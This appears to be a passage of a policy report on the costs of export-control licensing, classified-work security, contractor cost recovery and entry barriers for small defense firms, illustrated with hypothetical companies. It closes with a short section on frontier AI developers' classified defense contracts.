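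The application also includes a technology control plan, which describes how the company will keep the technology from unauthorized foreign persons. Larkfield's plan might restrict the cooling-unit folder to named users, keep the drawings out of shared meeting rooms and require someone to update the access list whenever an employee changes projects. The plan costs little to write, and most of the expense comes from following it every day.

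After approval, the engineer must certify in writing that she understands the license conditions. Larkfield keeps records for five years and reports each year on her job and immigration status. The license is valid only while her visa and work authorization are valid. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that companies often report "no change" when a visa has expired.

Her access to the housing drawings requires a separate approval from the State Department, because they fall under the ITAR.

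### Waiting times

The government processed about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2023 it processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days, approving 85 percent, returning 13 percent without a decision and denying 2 percent. A company that waited the 2023 average for an official classification and then the 2025 average for a license would wait about 263 days in total.

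In a July letter to the bureau, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) linked the delays to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 percent of its staff. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so nearly all of the measured increase predates the current administration.

The average can also leave out the longest waits, because it covers only applications the government has finished processing. The Senate letter cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely, despite a 90-day legal limit for deciding them or referring them to the President. Some companies told the US-China Business Council that applications had been pending for one to two years. In the council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56 percent said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Companies that trade with China probably have harder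 cases than a firm seeking access for a German engineer. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the think tank CSIS, also found much longer waits than the official average, but its sample leaned toward semiconductor exporters.

These figures mostly reflect shipments of goods, so they are an imperfect guide to employee licenses. An older count suggests that the government rarely refuses them. In fiscal 2001, the Commerce Department approved 822 employee licenses and rejected three, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. The approved employee licenses made up almost 10 percent of all licenses the department approved and generally lasted two years.

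### Fees and official estimates of paperwork

The Commerce Department charges nothing for a license application, but the State Department charges companies an annual registration fee. Manufacturers of defense articles must pay it even if they don't export. About 14,500 companies and other entities were registered when the fees rose in January 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense import export registration fees to see significant increase*. The increase was the first since 2008, Holland & Knight (2024) noted.

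| State Department approvals in the previous year | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| None, or a new registrant | $3,000 |
| One to five | $4,000 |
| More than five | $4,000, plus $1,100 for each approval beyond five |

According to Expeditors' *State Department Increases ITAR Registration Fees*, the charge for each extra approval used to be $250 and began after the tenth approval, whereas it now begins after the fifth. A company with 25 approvals now pays $26,000, four times the $6,500 it would have paid before. Some summaries, including JD Supra's *ITAR Fees Overhaul*, give the new charge as $1,110, which was a mistake in the proposed rule that the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) corrected.

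If a company's ITAR registration fee exceeds 3 percent of the total value of its approvals, the company instead pays 3 percent of that value or $4,000, whichever is greater, according to PilieroMazza's *ITAR registration fees increase*. A company with 25 approvals worth $400,000 in total would pay $12,000 instead of $26,000.

The official estimates of paperwork time are low. In their rule notices, the Commerce Department estimates about half an hour for a submission through its licensing system, and the State Department estimates an hour for its standard export application, the DSP-5. Half an hour costs about $63 at the $125 hourly rate used for Larkfield's engineers. The Commerce estimate averages many kinds of submissions and is hard to believe for an application that includes a detailed letter, a full resume and a technology control plan. If such an application took twenty hours, which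 is a guess, it would cost $2,500.

### Published and fundamental research

The EAR do not cover unclassified technology that a company has made public without restriction, or technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, so it needs no EAR license for either. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

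Suppose Larkfield's scientists study a new detector material and plan to publish everything they learn. Larkfield can share the results with a Chinese colleague on a work visa without a license. If the company decides six months later to keep the results as a trade secret, they become subject to the EAR from then on. Larkfield must then determine their export classification and may need a license to keep sharing them with her. A short delay to check for patentable ideas does not make the results subject to the EAR, as long as the scientists remain free to publish afterward.

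The exclusion covers the results of the research but not all the information used to produce them. If the scientists need a supplier's controlled design data, their Chinese colleague may need a license to see it, even though the team will publish its findings.

Research firms must weigh the cost of licensing against the commercial value of secrecy. A university laboratory that publishes nearly all its work may rarely need a license, while a company doing similar experiments must determine the export classification of any work it does not publish. Some of that work will need no license, because not everything subject to the EAR requires one. The ITAR are stricter for companies, because their exclusion for fundamental research covers only work at accredited US universities.

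In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced computing and chipmaking technology to China but did not require licenses to release that technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. Officials concluded that licensing could harm American companies' innovation and technological leadership. The Commerce Department's inspector general's office warned that the exclusion could let the technology reach China's military. *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) reports that the government relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking foreign nationals' access but did not check whether those systems worked. Companies covered by the exclusion save the cost of licenses but still have to prevent illegal exports of the technology.

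### Penalties

In 2023, civil penalties under the EAR could reach $353,534 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal penalties could reach $1 million and 20 years in prison. The ITAR carry the same criminal maximums, and their civil penalties can exceed $1.2 million per violation. The agency enforcing either set of rules can also bar a company from exporting, which could cost a firm with foreign customers more than any fine.

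The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed $108.1 million in civil penalties in 53 cases in fiscal 2025. One case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million. The other 52 averaged about $251,000, which is a better guide to the penalty an ordinary company might face, although most export cases involve shipments rather than employees.

The best-known case involving employees is that of FLIR Systems, another maker of infrared cameras. In 2018 it agreed to a $30 million settlement with the State Department over alleged ITAR violations, which included giving employees from other countries unauthorized access to technical data. The department suspended half the penalty on the condition that FLIR spend the money on compliance. The settlement also covered other alleged violations, so the full amount cannot be attributed to employee access.

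Many violations come from ignorance. Nine universities told the Commerce Department that they might have broken the deemed-export rules, four of them by releasing technology to Iranian nationals. Most had not understood the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024).

### When refusing non-citizens breaks the law

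Hiring only citizens to avoid these requirements can be illegal. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more workers from rejecting citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export law does not require it, because all of these people may see controlled technology without a license.

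Larkfield can therefore require citizenship for a job on the camera's classified mode, which needs a clearance, but not for a job on the cooling unit. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in a 2019 settlement with the Justice Department after it misunderstood the export rules and limited some job postings to citizens, or to citizens and permanent residents.

Employers can face penalties for requesting the wrong documents during export checks. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport for these checks. The company had also combined them with its checks of new employees' permission to work in the United States. Keeping the two separate and asking every recruit the same questions about US-person status reduces the risk of penalties.

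People on temporary work visas have less protection. An employer can generally reject a visa holder to avoid applying for an export license, but rejecting someone for being Chinese or Iranian may be national-origin discrimination.

### The annual cost for 50 affected employees

Suppose a firm employs 50 engineers who each need an EAR license, and ten of the 50 are new hires each year. Suppose also that each license lasts two years, as was usual in 2001, and that an engineer costs $250,000 a year, or $125 an hour. The firm also makes a defense article, so it must register with the State Department, but none of the 50 needs ITAR data.

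| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| License applications | 25 a year, 20 hours each | $62,500 |
| Yearly reports and visa checks | 2 hours for each of 50 people | $12,500 |
| Compliance officer | Half of a $250,000 position | $125,000 |
| Access controls on files | $500 for each of 50 people | $25,000 |
| ITAR registration | No approvals in the previous year | $3,000 |
| Waiting | 10 new hires lose half their work for 62 days | $212,300 |
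| Total | | $440,300 |

The compliance officer classifies technology, maintains the technology control plan and trains staff. The total cost is about $8,800 per affected employee, or 3.5 percent of what each one costs the firm. Nearly half comes from work lost while new hires wait. The firm's total would fall to $228,000 if the new hires had enough uncontrolled work to stay fully productive, and rise to $853,000 if they lost half their work for six months.

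Under the Commerce Department's half-hour estimate, the applications would cost about $1,600 instead of $62,500. If the engineers also needed 25 State Department approvals a year, the registration fee would rise by up to $23,000, not including the cost of the extra paperwork.

The engineers' nationalities affect the cost more than any of these paperwork assumptions. If all 50 came from countries to which the firm could send its technology without a license, it would not have to file applications, write yearly reports or wait for approval, and the cost would fall to $153,000. But a firm that chose recruits by nationality to save money could face a discrimination claim.

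## How contractors recover security costs from the government

A contractor can recover much of its security spending from the government, but how much depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's actual costs, within limits, and usually a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price in advance, and the company keeps the gain or bears the loss if its costs differ from what it expected.

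### The security agreement

Under the DD 441, the Department of Defense (2020) commits no money and accepts no liability for what a company spends to follow the NISPOM, so any payment must come through other contracts. If Larkfield's classified contract falls through, the company has no contract to which it can charge the staff time it spent getting cleared.

The duties can also last longer than the contract that pays for them, because the agreement applies for as long as the company has classified information. If Larkfield keeps copies of its test results for the two years allowed after a contract ends, it has to keep paying for the safe and the alarm during those years.

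### Allowable, reasonable and allocable costs

The government reimburses only allowable costs, as defined in Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The current text of Part 31 is online as *FAR Overhaul*. An allowable cost must be reasonable and allocable, and it must comply with the applicable accounting standards, the contract's terms and Part 31's limits on particular kinds of spending.

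A cost is reasonable if it is no more than a prudent person running a competitive business would pay. Costs are not presumed reasonable, so if a contracting officer questions Larkfield's alarm bill, Larkfield has to show that the bill is reasonable. Pay is reasonable if it suits the work, and officials may compare it with pay at firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Larkfield could therefore defend a premium for cleared engineers more easily if nearby contractors pay one too.

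A cost is allocable to a contract if the company incurred it specifically for that contract, or if it benefits several contracts and can be divided among them in proportion to the benefit. A cost necessary to run the business as a whole is also allocable, even if it has no direct link to any one contract.

Security spending easily passes these tests in principle. Part 31 lists plant protection among allowable costs, including guards' wages and equipment, depreciation on security installations, and "necessary expenses to comply with military requirements." Disputes are more likely to be about the amount, the company's records or which contract should bear the cost. An engineer who is also a small firm's FSO needs to record how she divides her time, because a contracting officer can reject a cost that lacks adequate support.

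Part 31 is still changing. Since February 1, 2026, defense contracting officers have used a rewritten text in place of the version in the Code of Federal Regulations, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31*. The rewrite keeps the same basic tests, and the department's own supplement adds no special limit on security costs. By September 18, the government had issued eight of the 12 proposed rules needed to make the wider overhaul permanent, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) quotes a White House budget official as saying on November 9 that the work was "in the middle of being completed."

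### Direct charges and overhead

A company charges a direct cost to the one contract that caused it. It collects indirect costs in a pool, such as overhead, and spreads the pool across its contracts in proportion to a common measure, often direct labor (the pay of people working on particular contracts).

*ECC International* (2021), a decision by the board that hears defense contract disputes (ASBCA), reproduces a construction contract schedule that shows what direct security charges can include. The schedule required a breakdown of labor costs for surveillance technicians, cleared guards, escorts and other security workers, including their wages, lodging and living expenses.

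Larkfield might treat its own costs this way:

| Security cost | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Escorts for a single contract's work | Direct charge to that contract |
| Test-bench enclosure that only the Air Force contract needs | Direct charge to that contract |
| FSO's salary | Overhead |
| Guards and badge readers for the whole site | Overhead |
| Pay of a new engineer with no work until her clearance arrives | Overhead |
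| Fine for an export violation | Not allowable |
| Interest on a loan to build a secure room | Not allowable |

The company must charge similar costs in the same way. If it puts the cost of safes for most contracts into overhead, it generally can't charge one customer directly for a safe bought in similar circumstances, because that customer would pay for its own safe and a share of everyone else's.

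### Recovering the cost of a secure room

A company usually recovers the cost of a room through depreciation, which spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the room. If a cost-reimbursement contract covered all of Larkfield's $540,000 of SCIF construction, Larkfield would recover $54,000 a year for ten years. But it has to pay the full $540,000 at the start. If it borrowed the money at 8 percent, the first year's interest would be about $43,000, and it couldn't bill the government for any of that interest. It could claim a standard allowance called the cost of money, but only if it had listed the allowance in its proposal.

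If the intelligence contract ended after three years, Larkfield would have recovered $162,000. Part 31 ordinarily allows the cost of an unused facility for no more than a year, and only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen that it would fall idle. Even if Larkfield recovered another full year's cost, which it could do only if it had other government work to charge, $324,000 would remain unrecovered. Larkfield couldn't charge the government for writing down the room's value, although separate rules on terminated contracts and disposal of equipment might let it recover some of the loss.

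Larkfield could reduce this risk before it builds the room. Part 31 encourages contracting officers to settle unusual costs in a written advance agreement, and it lists idle facilities as one of the costs such an agreement can cover. If Larkfield expected from the start to use the room for only three years, it could also argue for depreciating it over three years, but the faster depreciation would make its proposal look more expensive than a rival's.

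Starting construction before the contract is awarded is riskier. The government can reimburse earlier spending if the company needed it to meet the proposed delivery schedule, but a company that loses the competition can't charge the spending to that contract.

### A two-point increase in the overhead rate

Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on security and has $100 million of direct labor:

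Increase in overhead rate = $2 million / $100 million = 2 percentage points

If its overhead rate was 80 percent of labor, it is now 82 percent. Each $100 of labor on any contract carries $2 of security cost. Suppose 60 percent of the labor is on cost-reimbursement contracts and the rest is divided as follows:

| Type of work | Direct labor | Share of security cost | How the company recovers it |
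|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement contracts | $60 million | $1.2 million | Bills it as incurred |
| Fixed-price government contracts | $30 million | $0.6 million | Prices agreed in advance |
| Commercial sales | $10 million | $0.2 million | Market prices |

The company bills $1.2 million as it spends the money and must recover the other $0.8 million through its prices. It may well do so, and will if it correctly predicted the full $2 million when it set those prices and customers accepted them.

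The contract types differ in who pays when the prediction is wrong. If security costs $2.5 million instead, the government pays $300,000 of the increase through the cost-reimbursement contracts, and the company loses the other $200,000 until it can raise prices on its other contracts. It can't move that loss to the cost-reimbursement contracts, because Part 31 does not allow companies to charge losses from one contract to another.

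It is hard to tell afterward whether a fixed price covered security. Under Part 31, the final price is an agreement on the total only, so the two sides may never have agreed on an amount for guards or alarms. This is one reason nobody can say how much of the $1.4 billion that contractors spent on security in 2017 they recovered.

The choice of overhead pool also affects how much a contractor recovers. Commercial customers get little benefit from rooms and staff for classified work. If the company put all $2 million in a separate pool for its government contracts, the rate on those contracts would be 2.22 points, and the cost-reimbursement contracts would bear $1.33 million instead of $1.2 million. Part 31 supports such a pool because it requires companies to group and divide costs by benefit. But once the government has accepted a measure for dividing costs, a company can't remove selected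 work from it just to get a better result.

### Why a small government business carries more risk

Suppose a contractor, Larkfield, spends $120,000 a year on security and has $6 million of direct labor, so security adds two percentage points to its overhead rate. Only a tenth of that labor is on its Air Force contract, and the rest is on commercial sales. Even if the Air Force reimburses all allowable costs, Larkfield can bill it for only $12,000 of the security spending. The other $108,000 has to come from commercial customers, who can buy from companies that have no classified work to support.

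Larkfield could use a separate pool and assign the whole $120,000 to the Air Force contract. That would add 20 percentage points to the overhead rate on $600,000 of labor. A large rival that adds only two points would, with the same labor cost, include $12,000 for security in its bid. To match that bid, Larkfield would have to absorb the $108,000 difference or save it somewhere else.

Large contractors can also spread security costs over their remaining contracts when one ends. If the $100 million company lost $20 million of its fixed-price work but still spent $2 million on security, its overhead rate would rise by half a percentage point, and its cost-reimbursement customers would pay $1.5 million toward security instead of $1.2 million. If Larkfield lost its only classified contract, it would have no government customer left to share the expense.

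Competition still limits what a large firm can charge. Agencies compare expected costs when they choose among bidders for cost-reimbursement work, so a company with a high overhead rate may lose the contract. Where competition is weak, Part 31 requires officials to examine costs with particular care. This review restrains costs less than a cheaper rival would, because officials have to find the excess and challenge it.

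### The move toward fixed prices

Executive Order 14402, which President Trump issued on April 30, 2026, made fixed-price contracts the default across the executive branch. A September 14 Pentagon memo keeps cost-reimbursement contracts for research and development on major systems but treats them as the exception elsewhere, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026). A proposed rule would require contracting officers to justify any other contract type and get approval for it. Comments were due October 19, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

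If these changes cut the share of cost-reimbursement labor in the earlier example from 60 to 30 percent, the company would bill only $600,000 of its security cost as incurred and would need to recover the other $1.4 million through prices. Under a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves on security, so it could profit from the change and would have more reason to spend as little as the rules permit.

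Two proposed changes may lower accounting costs. The September memo proposes narrowing the use of the Cost Accounting Standards, a set of accounting rules for government contracts, and relying more on ordinary business accounting. In March, the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026) had already proposed raising the standards' dollar thresholds. Neither proposal would make the government pay security costs that a company left out of a fixed price.

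### When security requirements change

A fixed price can still change under the standard security clause. If the government changes the classification or security requirements after the contract date, and the change raises or lowers the company's costs, the parties make an equitable adjustment to the contract. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* contains one version of the clause. If the Air Force raised the camera's classified mode from Secret to Top Secret, Larkfield could ask for the cost of the extra protection. If the Air Force declassified the mode, it could ask Larkfield for a lower price.

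The clause doesn't help a company that overlooked a requirement already in the contract. The DD 254 is the usual guide to security requirements, but some requirements sometimes appear elsewhere in the contract, according to the notice that added the NISPOM to the Code of Federal Regulations. A bidder that budgets from the DD 254 alone could miss them.

Contractors had six months to comply with the NISPOM after it became a regulation in February 2021, which gave them time to work out the cost and request contract adjustments. A request may not be worthwhile for small changes. Under the Defense Department's assumptions, a firm with ten cleared employees would spend about $310 a year on the new foreign-travel reports, but about $625 on reviewing its contracts before writing a request.

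### Recovering CMMC costs

In its 2024 CMMC rule, the Defense Department said it had no plans to reimburse companies separately for cybersecurity or certification, but that they could recover the cost through competitively set prices. A company with cost-reimbursement contracts can also include allowable CMMC costs in its overhead, as it can with the cost of guards.

Critics object that subcontractors on fixed prices cannot recover the money this way. Part 31 partly supports this objection, because its rules on reimbursing a subcontractor's costs stop at the first firm-fixed-price subcontract in the chain. If Larkfield pays a heat-treatment shop a fixed price per part, the shop can't bill the government for its assessment, however reasonable the cost, and has to persuade Larkfield to pay more.

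The smaller a shop's defense sales, the more it has to raise prices to recover its security costs. The department estimates that certification costs a small company about $35,000 a year. A shop with $5 million in annual defense sales could cover that by raising prices 0.7 percent, but a shop with $500,000 would need to raise them 7 percent. A shop with a fixed multiyear price can't raise it until the agreement ends, unless Larkfield agrees to reopen the agreement.

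The department's position is more convincing for new contracts that require certification from every bidder. All bidders then have a similar expense, and prices can rise to cover it, although larger firms can still spread it over more sales. The suspension of Phase 2 removed that requirement. A supplier that had already paid for certification now competes with firms that can win the same government contracts with a self-assessment.

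## What it costs a new firm to enter classified work

An established contractor pays for security out of the revenue from its classified contracts. A new firm has to pay for a security officer, engineers waiting for clearances and perhaps a secure room before it has any such revenue. It also needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it before it can start the clearance process.

The sponsor usually relies on the contract's DD 254 form to show that a company needs access. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) found that agencies rarely issue the form before they award the contract, and that some contracting officers don't know how to sponsor a company or would rather leave sponsorship to a large contractor. A new firm can therefore need a clearance to win the contract that would let it get one.

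A company can usually bid without a clearance if bidders don't need to see anything classified, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*. But contracting officers with urgent needs often choose vendors that already have secure space, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*. The Defense Department's Enhanced Security Program lets experts from uncleared companies take part in Secret discussions, but none of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it.

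### A 27-month timeline

Suppose Millbrook, a software company with 40 employees, wants Secret work and then Top Secret work that involves intelligence material. None of its managers has held a clearance. Each employee costs $250,000 a year. One spends half her time as the facility security officer (FSO). Millbrook assigns eight engineers to each contract, and they get half as much work done while they wait for clearances. The company does the Secret work at an Air Force site and builds a $540,000 sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) for the Top Secret work.

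| Months | What happens | Security spending | Pay for lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Millbrook wins a Secret contract, finds a sponsor and prepares its papers | $51,000 | None |
| 4–10 | DCSA processes the company, and the first team waits | $73,000 | $583,000 |
| 11–12 | Secret work begins at the Air Force site | $21,000 | None |
| 13–20 | Millbrook wins a Top Secret contract and starts on the SCIF, and a second team waits for clearances | $623,000 | $667,000 |
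| 21–27 | The second team has its clearances but waits for the SCIF | $73,000 | $583,000 |
| Total | | $841,000 | $1,833,000 |

Security spending in the table consists of the facility security officer's time, the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) and an assumed $20,000 for lawyers in the first stage. The table leaves out computers, travel and anything the government later reimburses.

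The seven-month wait for Secret work starts with DCSA's welcome email. Millbrook submits its managers' questionnaires and fingerprints together on day 45, because DCSA's instructions no longer allow the 14 extra days in its 2021 handbook. At September's average times for investigation and adjudication, the managers would get their clearances around day 221. The timeline assumes the engineers get theirs at the same time.

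For the Top Secret contract, the average clearance takes eight months. The SCIF takes 15 months, the midpoint of the range that industry members gave NISPPAC for accreditation. That may be too short, because the advisory firm Plante Moran estimates six to 18 months for accreditation alone, not counting planning and construction.

Millbrook needs about $707,000 before it starts its first classified work. That is less than one month's pay and overhead for the whole company, and a startup that recently raised funding could probably afford it. The Top Secret stage costs another $1.95 million.

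Delay becomes the largest cost early. In the Secret stage, before the end of month 4, the first month of waiting, pay for lost work exceeds everything Millbrook has spent on security. In the Top Secret stage, it exceeds the cost of the SCIF and the FSO's time in month 20. If the engineers had enough unclassified work to lose only a tenth of their time, delay would cost $367,000 and the SCIF would be the largest expense.

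Each extra month of waiting costs about $94,000, including the facility security officer, and many new firms should expect at least one extra month. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reported in its December 2025 newsletter that it returned 67 percent of facility clearance packages because something was missing or incomplete, often an ownership chart.

Venture funding can lengthen the wait, because DCSA has to trace the investors. MITRE found that review and mitigation of foreign ownership commonly take 40 weeks or more, and it recommended training DCSA's staff in venture capital and startup share structures. If a 40-week review began on day 20, when Millbrook's forms were due, it would end on day 300 and add about $240,000 to the Secret stage.

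A company that needs a SIPRNet connection at its own office may wait much longer. Interviewees told MITRE that getting connected often takes two years, and that the contract requiring the connection often ends before then.

### What startups and small firms report

The best-known evidence on entry barriers is Decker and Sheinbaum's late 2023 survey of 859 companies, reported in *Shining a Light on the Defense Department's Industrial Base Problems* (2024). About a quarter of the companies had raised private venture capital. Access to classified environments was the greatest barrier for 44 percent, ahead of licenses and certifications (18 percent), test facilities (15 percent) and data (14 percent). Companies whose leaders had no government experience struggled most. One respondent said they could not meet clients without a clearance or get a clearance without a client, and called this "an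 unsolvable problem."

The 44 percent figure that reform advocates often cite comes from a question that compared classified access with other kinds of access. Separate questions covered slow contract awards and intellectual property, so the survey can't show whether classification is a bigger problem than either. Decker and Sheinbaum recruited respondents through grant recipients, investors' portfolios, personal networks and LinkedIn, and they published no separate ranking for venture-backed firms.

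MITRE's study also draws on less data than its summary suggests. MITRE collected data from 105 organizations, including 28 small businesses and five nontraditional contractors. The summary refers to the experiences of 6,734 companies, a figure that includes the companies represented by the participating trade councils and security providers.

Decker and Sheinbaum cite a 43 percent decline over a decade in the number of small firms in defense. Yet the Defense Department's contract spending with small businesses rose by about 15 percent, according to a 2021 GAO finding reported in Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation*. If the two figures cover the same years, average spending per small firm roughly doubled.

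Classification rules probably explain only a small part of the decline. The department has far more contractors than cleared facilities, so most small suppliers never had a clearance to maintain. Some may have left because they couldn't get one, but nobody has counted them.

Companies give many other reasons for leaving or staying away. Respondents to the 2023 survey complained about waiting nine months for an award, failing to find the office that controls the budget, and losing rights to their own technology. An airworthiness certificate can cost more than $2 million. In MITRE's *State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), the three most cited causes of nontraditional contractors' difficulties were not specific to security. Of 1,235 respondents, 54 percent blamed inflexible or complex purchasing, and about a third each cited cost-type contracts and supply chain reliability.

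### Using someone else's secure space

A new firm can avoid building a SCIF, but it must still obtain clearances for itself and its employees, train those employees and report to DCSA.

| Route | Published price | Who controls access | What else the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's site | None | The agency | Send its staff there |
| Cleared partner | None, but firms report lower margins | The partner | Protect its own designs from the partner |
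| Rented SCIF | None | The operator and the accrediting agency | Get approval for its contract to use the room |
| Government mobile SCIF | Undecided | The Department of War | Get approval and a place in the schedule |
| Authorized software platform | None for classified platforms | The platform's owner and the authorizing agency | Secure its own software and accounts |

**Working at the customer's site** is the simplest option. Millbrook would hold a facility clearance without approved storage, which the industry calls a non-possessing clearance. This works once Millbrook has a contract, but before then it may need a government reading room to see a classified request for proposals. Small companies told MITRE that such rooms are hard to get into.

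A cleared partner can sponsor Millbrook and often knows the process better than an agency does, but Millbrook may have to accept a lower margin and show its technology to a possible competitor. Giving up 5 percent of a $2 million subcontract would cost Millbrook $100,000, slightly more than one month's delay, so the deal would save money if the partner got the work started two months sooner. Millbrook can't instead win the main contract and leave all the classified work to a cleared subcontractor, because the prime contractor needs a clearance too.

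**Rented SCIFs** save the most time for a company that already has cleared staff. In the timeline, Millbrook's second team waits seven months for the room after its clearances arrive and loses $583,000 in work. Renting a room that was ready in month 21 would avoid both that loss and the $540,000 construction cost. Over a three-year contract, rent of $180,000 a year would equal the construction cost alone.

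Operators don't publish their rents, so it is hard to say how many small firms could afford them. One company told MITRE that an operator demanded a nonrefundable fee to reserve space for a proposal. MITRE couldn't verify this, but recommended banning such fees. If the fee were $10,000 and a company won one bid in five, it would spend $50,000 on fees per contract won.

Approval is the other difficulty. The government has traditionally accredited commercial classified space for one customer and contract at a time, which removes much of the benefit of sharing. Congress backed shared space in laws for fiscal 2018 and 2022, but little changed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Section 874 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act then told the Defense Secretary to set up a pilot program for small businesses, nontraditional contractors and universities, according to GovWin's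 *Small Business Sections in the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*. Companies MITRE interviewed in the second half of 2025 still described approvals for shared use as uneven and unpredictable. Another bill, H.R. 6326, would call for a proposal to make shared commercial facilities valid workplaces for all types of classified work the department authorizes, according to Congress Docket.

On September 3, 2026, the Department of War (2026) announced the Secure Space Network, a plan to build about 50 **mobile SCIFs** and place them at military bases, small-business assistance centers and other sites. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that the department has not said whether companies will have to pay. For each mobile SCIF, there are about 174 cleared facilities without approved storage,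 based on the department's older counts. Many of those facilities don't need a SCIF, but a company that wants a room every day for two years probably can't rely on the network.

### Software platforms with an existing authorization

A software company can save work by running its product on a platform that the government has already authorized. The company inherits the platform's safeguards, such as network monitoring and guards at the data center, and documents only the ones it runs itself.

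As an invented example, suppose an agency requires 300 safeguards, the platform covers 200, and each takes ten hours to document and test at $125 an hour. Millbrook would save $250,000 and still have $125,000 of work to do. The actual saving depends on whether reviewers accept the platform's authorization. Companies told MITRE that reviewers disagree about what a system inherits and sometimes make them repeat the process for an identical design. DCSA has also asked contractors to get the information owner's permission, which can take months, before using a classified cloud that DCSA has already authorized.

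Using an authorized platform doesn't give a firm's employees security clearances. Millbrook's software could be running on a Secret network while its engineers were still barred from seeing the data or fixing faults there.

The Army is testing a similar arrangement for unclassified work through its NCODE program, which gives small businesses a protected online workspace that meets CMMC requirements. An approved provider contacts eligible companies and agrees with each on which security duties the company keeps, according to Exostar, one of the providers. The Army set aside about $26 million in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces effort to help small business meet cybersecurity requirements*, but Breaking Defense (2024) described a two-year pilot costing $26 million in total. Neither source gives a price per company.

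### Whether entry costs protect incumbents

Large contractors already have cleared staff and secure rooms, so they can start a new classified contract with little of the expense that Millbrook faces. Decker and Sheinbaum argue that this shields them from competition even when their technology is worse, because an official can easily justify rejecting an uncleared newcomer as too risky. MITRE adds that when agencies leave sponsorship to large contractors, those contractors decide which small companies can enter classified work.

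New firms can still enter the market. DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025, although some probably went to new sites of companies that were already cleared.

Defenders of strict entry rules can reply that the rules keep out firms that would lose the secrets. A company that can't produce an accurate chart of its owners, for example, may not be ready to protect a weapon design. GAO reports that foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year. A small firm can be an easy target, especially if it does little to carry out its written insider threat program.

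That reply justifies the checks on owners, managers and staff better than it justifies the waiting. More than two-thirds of Millbrook's $2.7 million is pay for lost work, which a careless company with rich investors could afford when a careful company without them might not. Companies' own mistakes cause some of the delay, but a company can't speed up an adjudication queue by having good security.

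Shared secure rooms could cut the cost of entry without weakening the checks on companies and people, though they need tight control over who sees what. It is unclear how much security the government would give up by also easing those checks, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often new and established contractors lose classified information.

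## How such requirements could come to apply to AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have only recently begun doing classified work. Most of that work is running finished models for the military. The research that produces the models is done separately, largely outside the security rules for defense contractors.

### Developers' existing defense work

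In summer 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Of the four, only Anthropic initially had models in classified use, through a partnership with the software contractor Palantir. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight already had contracts and others were still settling the details.

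Anthropic was not among the eight. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, and the Pentagon has since stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Civilian agencies can still buy them. An agreement announced on October 27 includes authorized systems for sensitive unclassified work, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

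OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety software around them, and cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers support the system. Employees who train the next model on the company's own network don't need clearances unless they also handle classified information.

Protecting the classified deployment does little to protect the model. If the same weights are stored both in an air-gapped Secret region and on servers that handle public requests, a thief can target the copy on the public servers.

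### Contracts, classification and export law

The Pentagon could require a developer to strengthen security in its own laboratories as a condition of buying its models. This would bind only companies that want the contract. Anthropic has kept selling to the rest of the government despite its exclusion by the Pentagon, but it went to court over the exclusion, so it did not consider the loss trivial.

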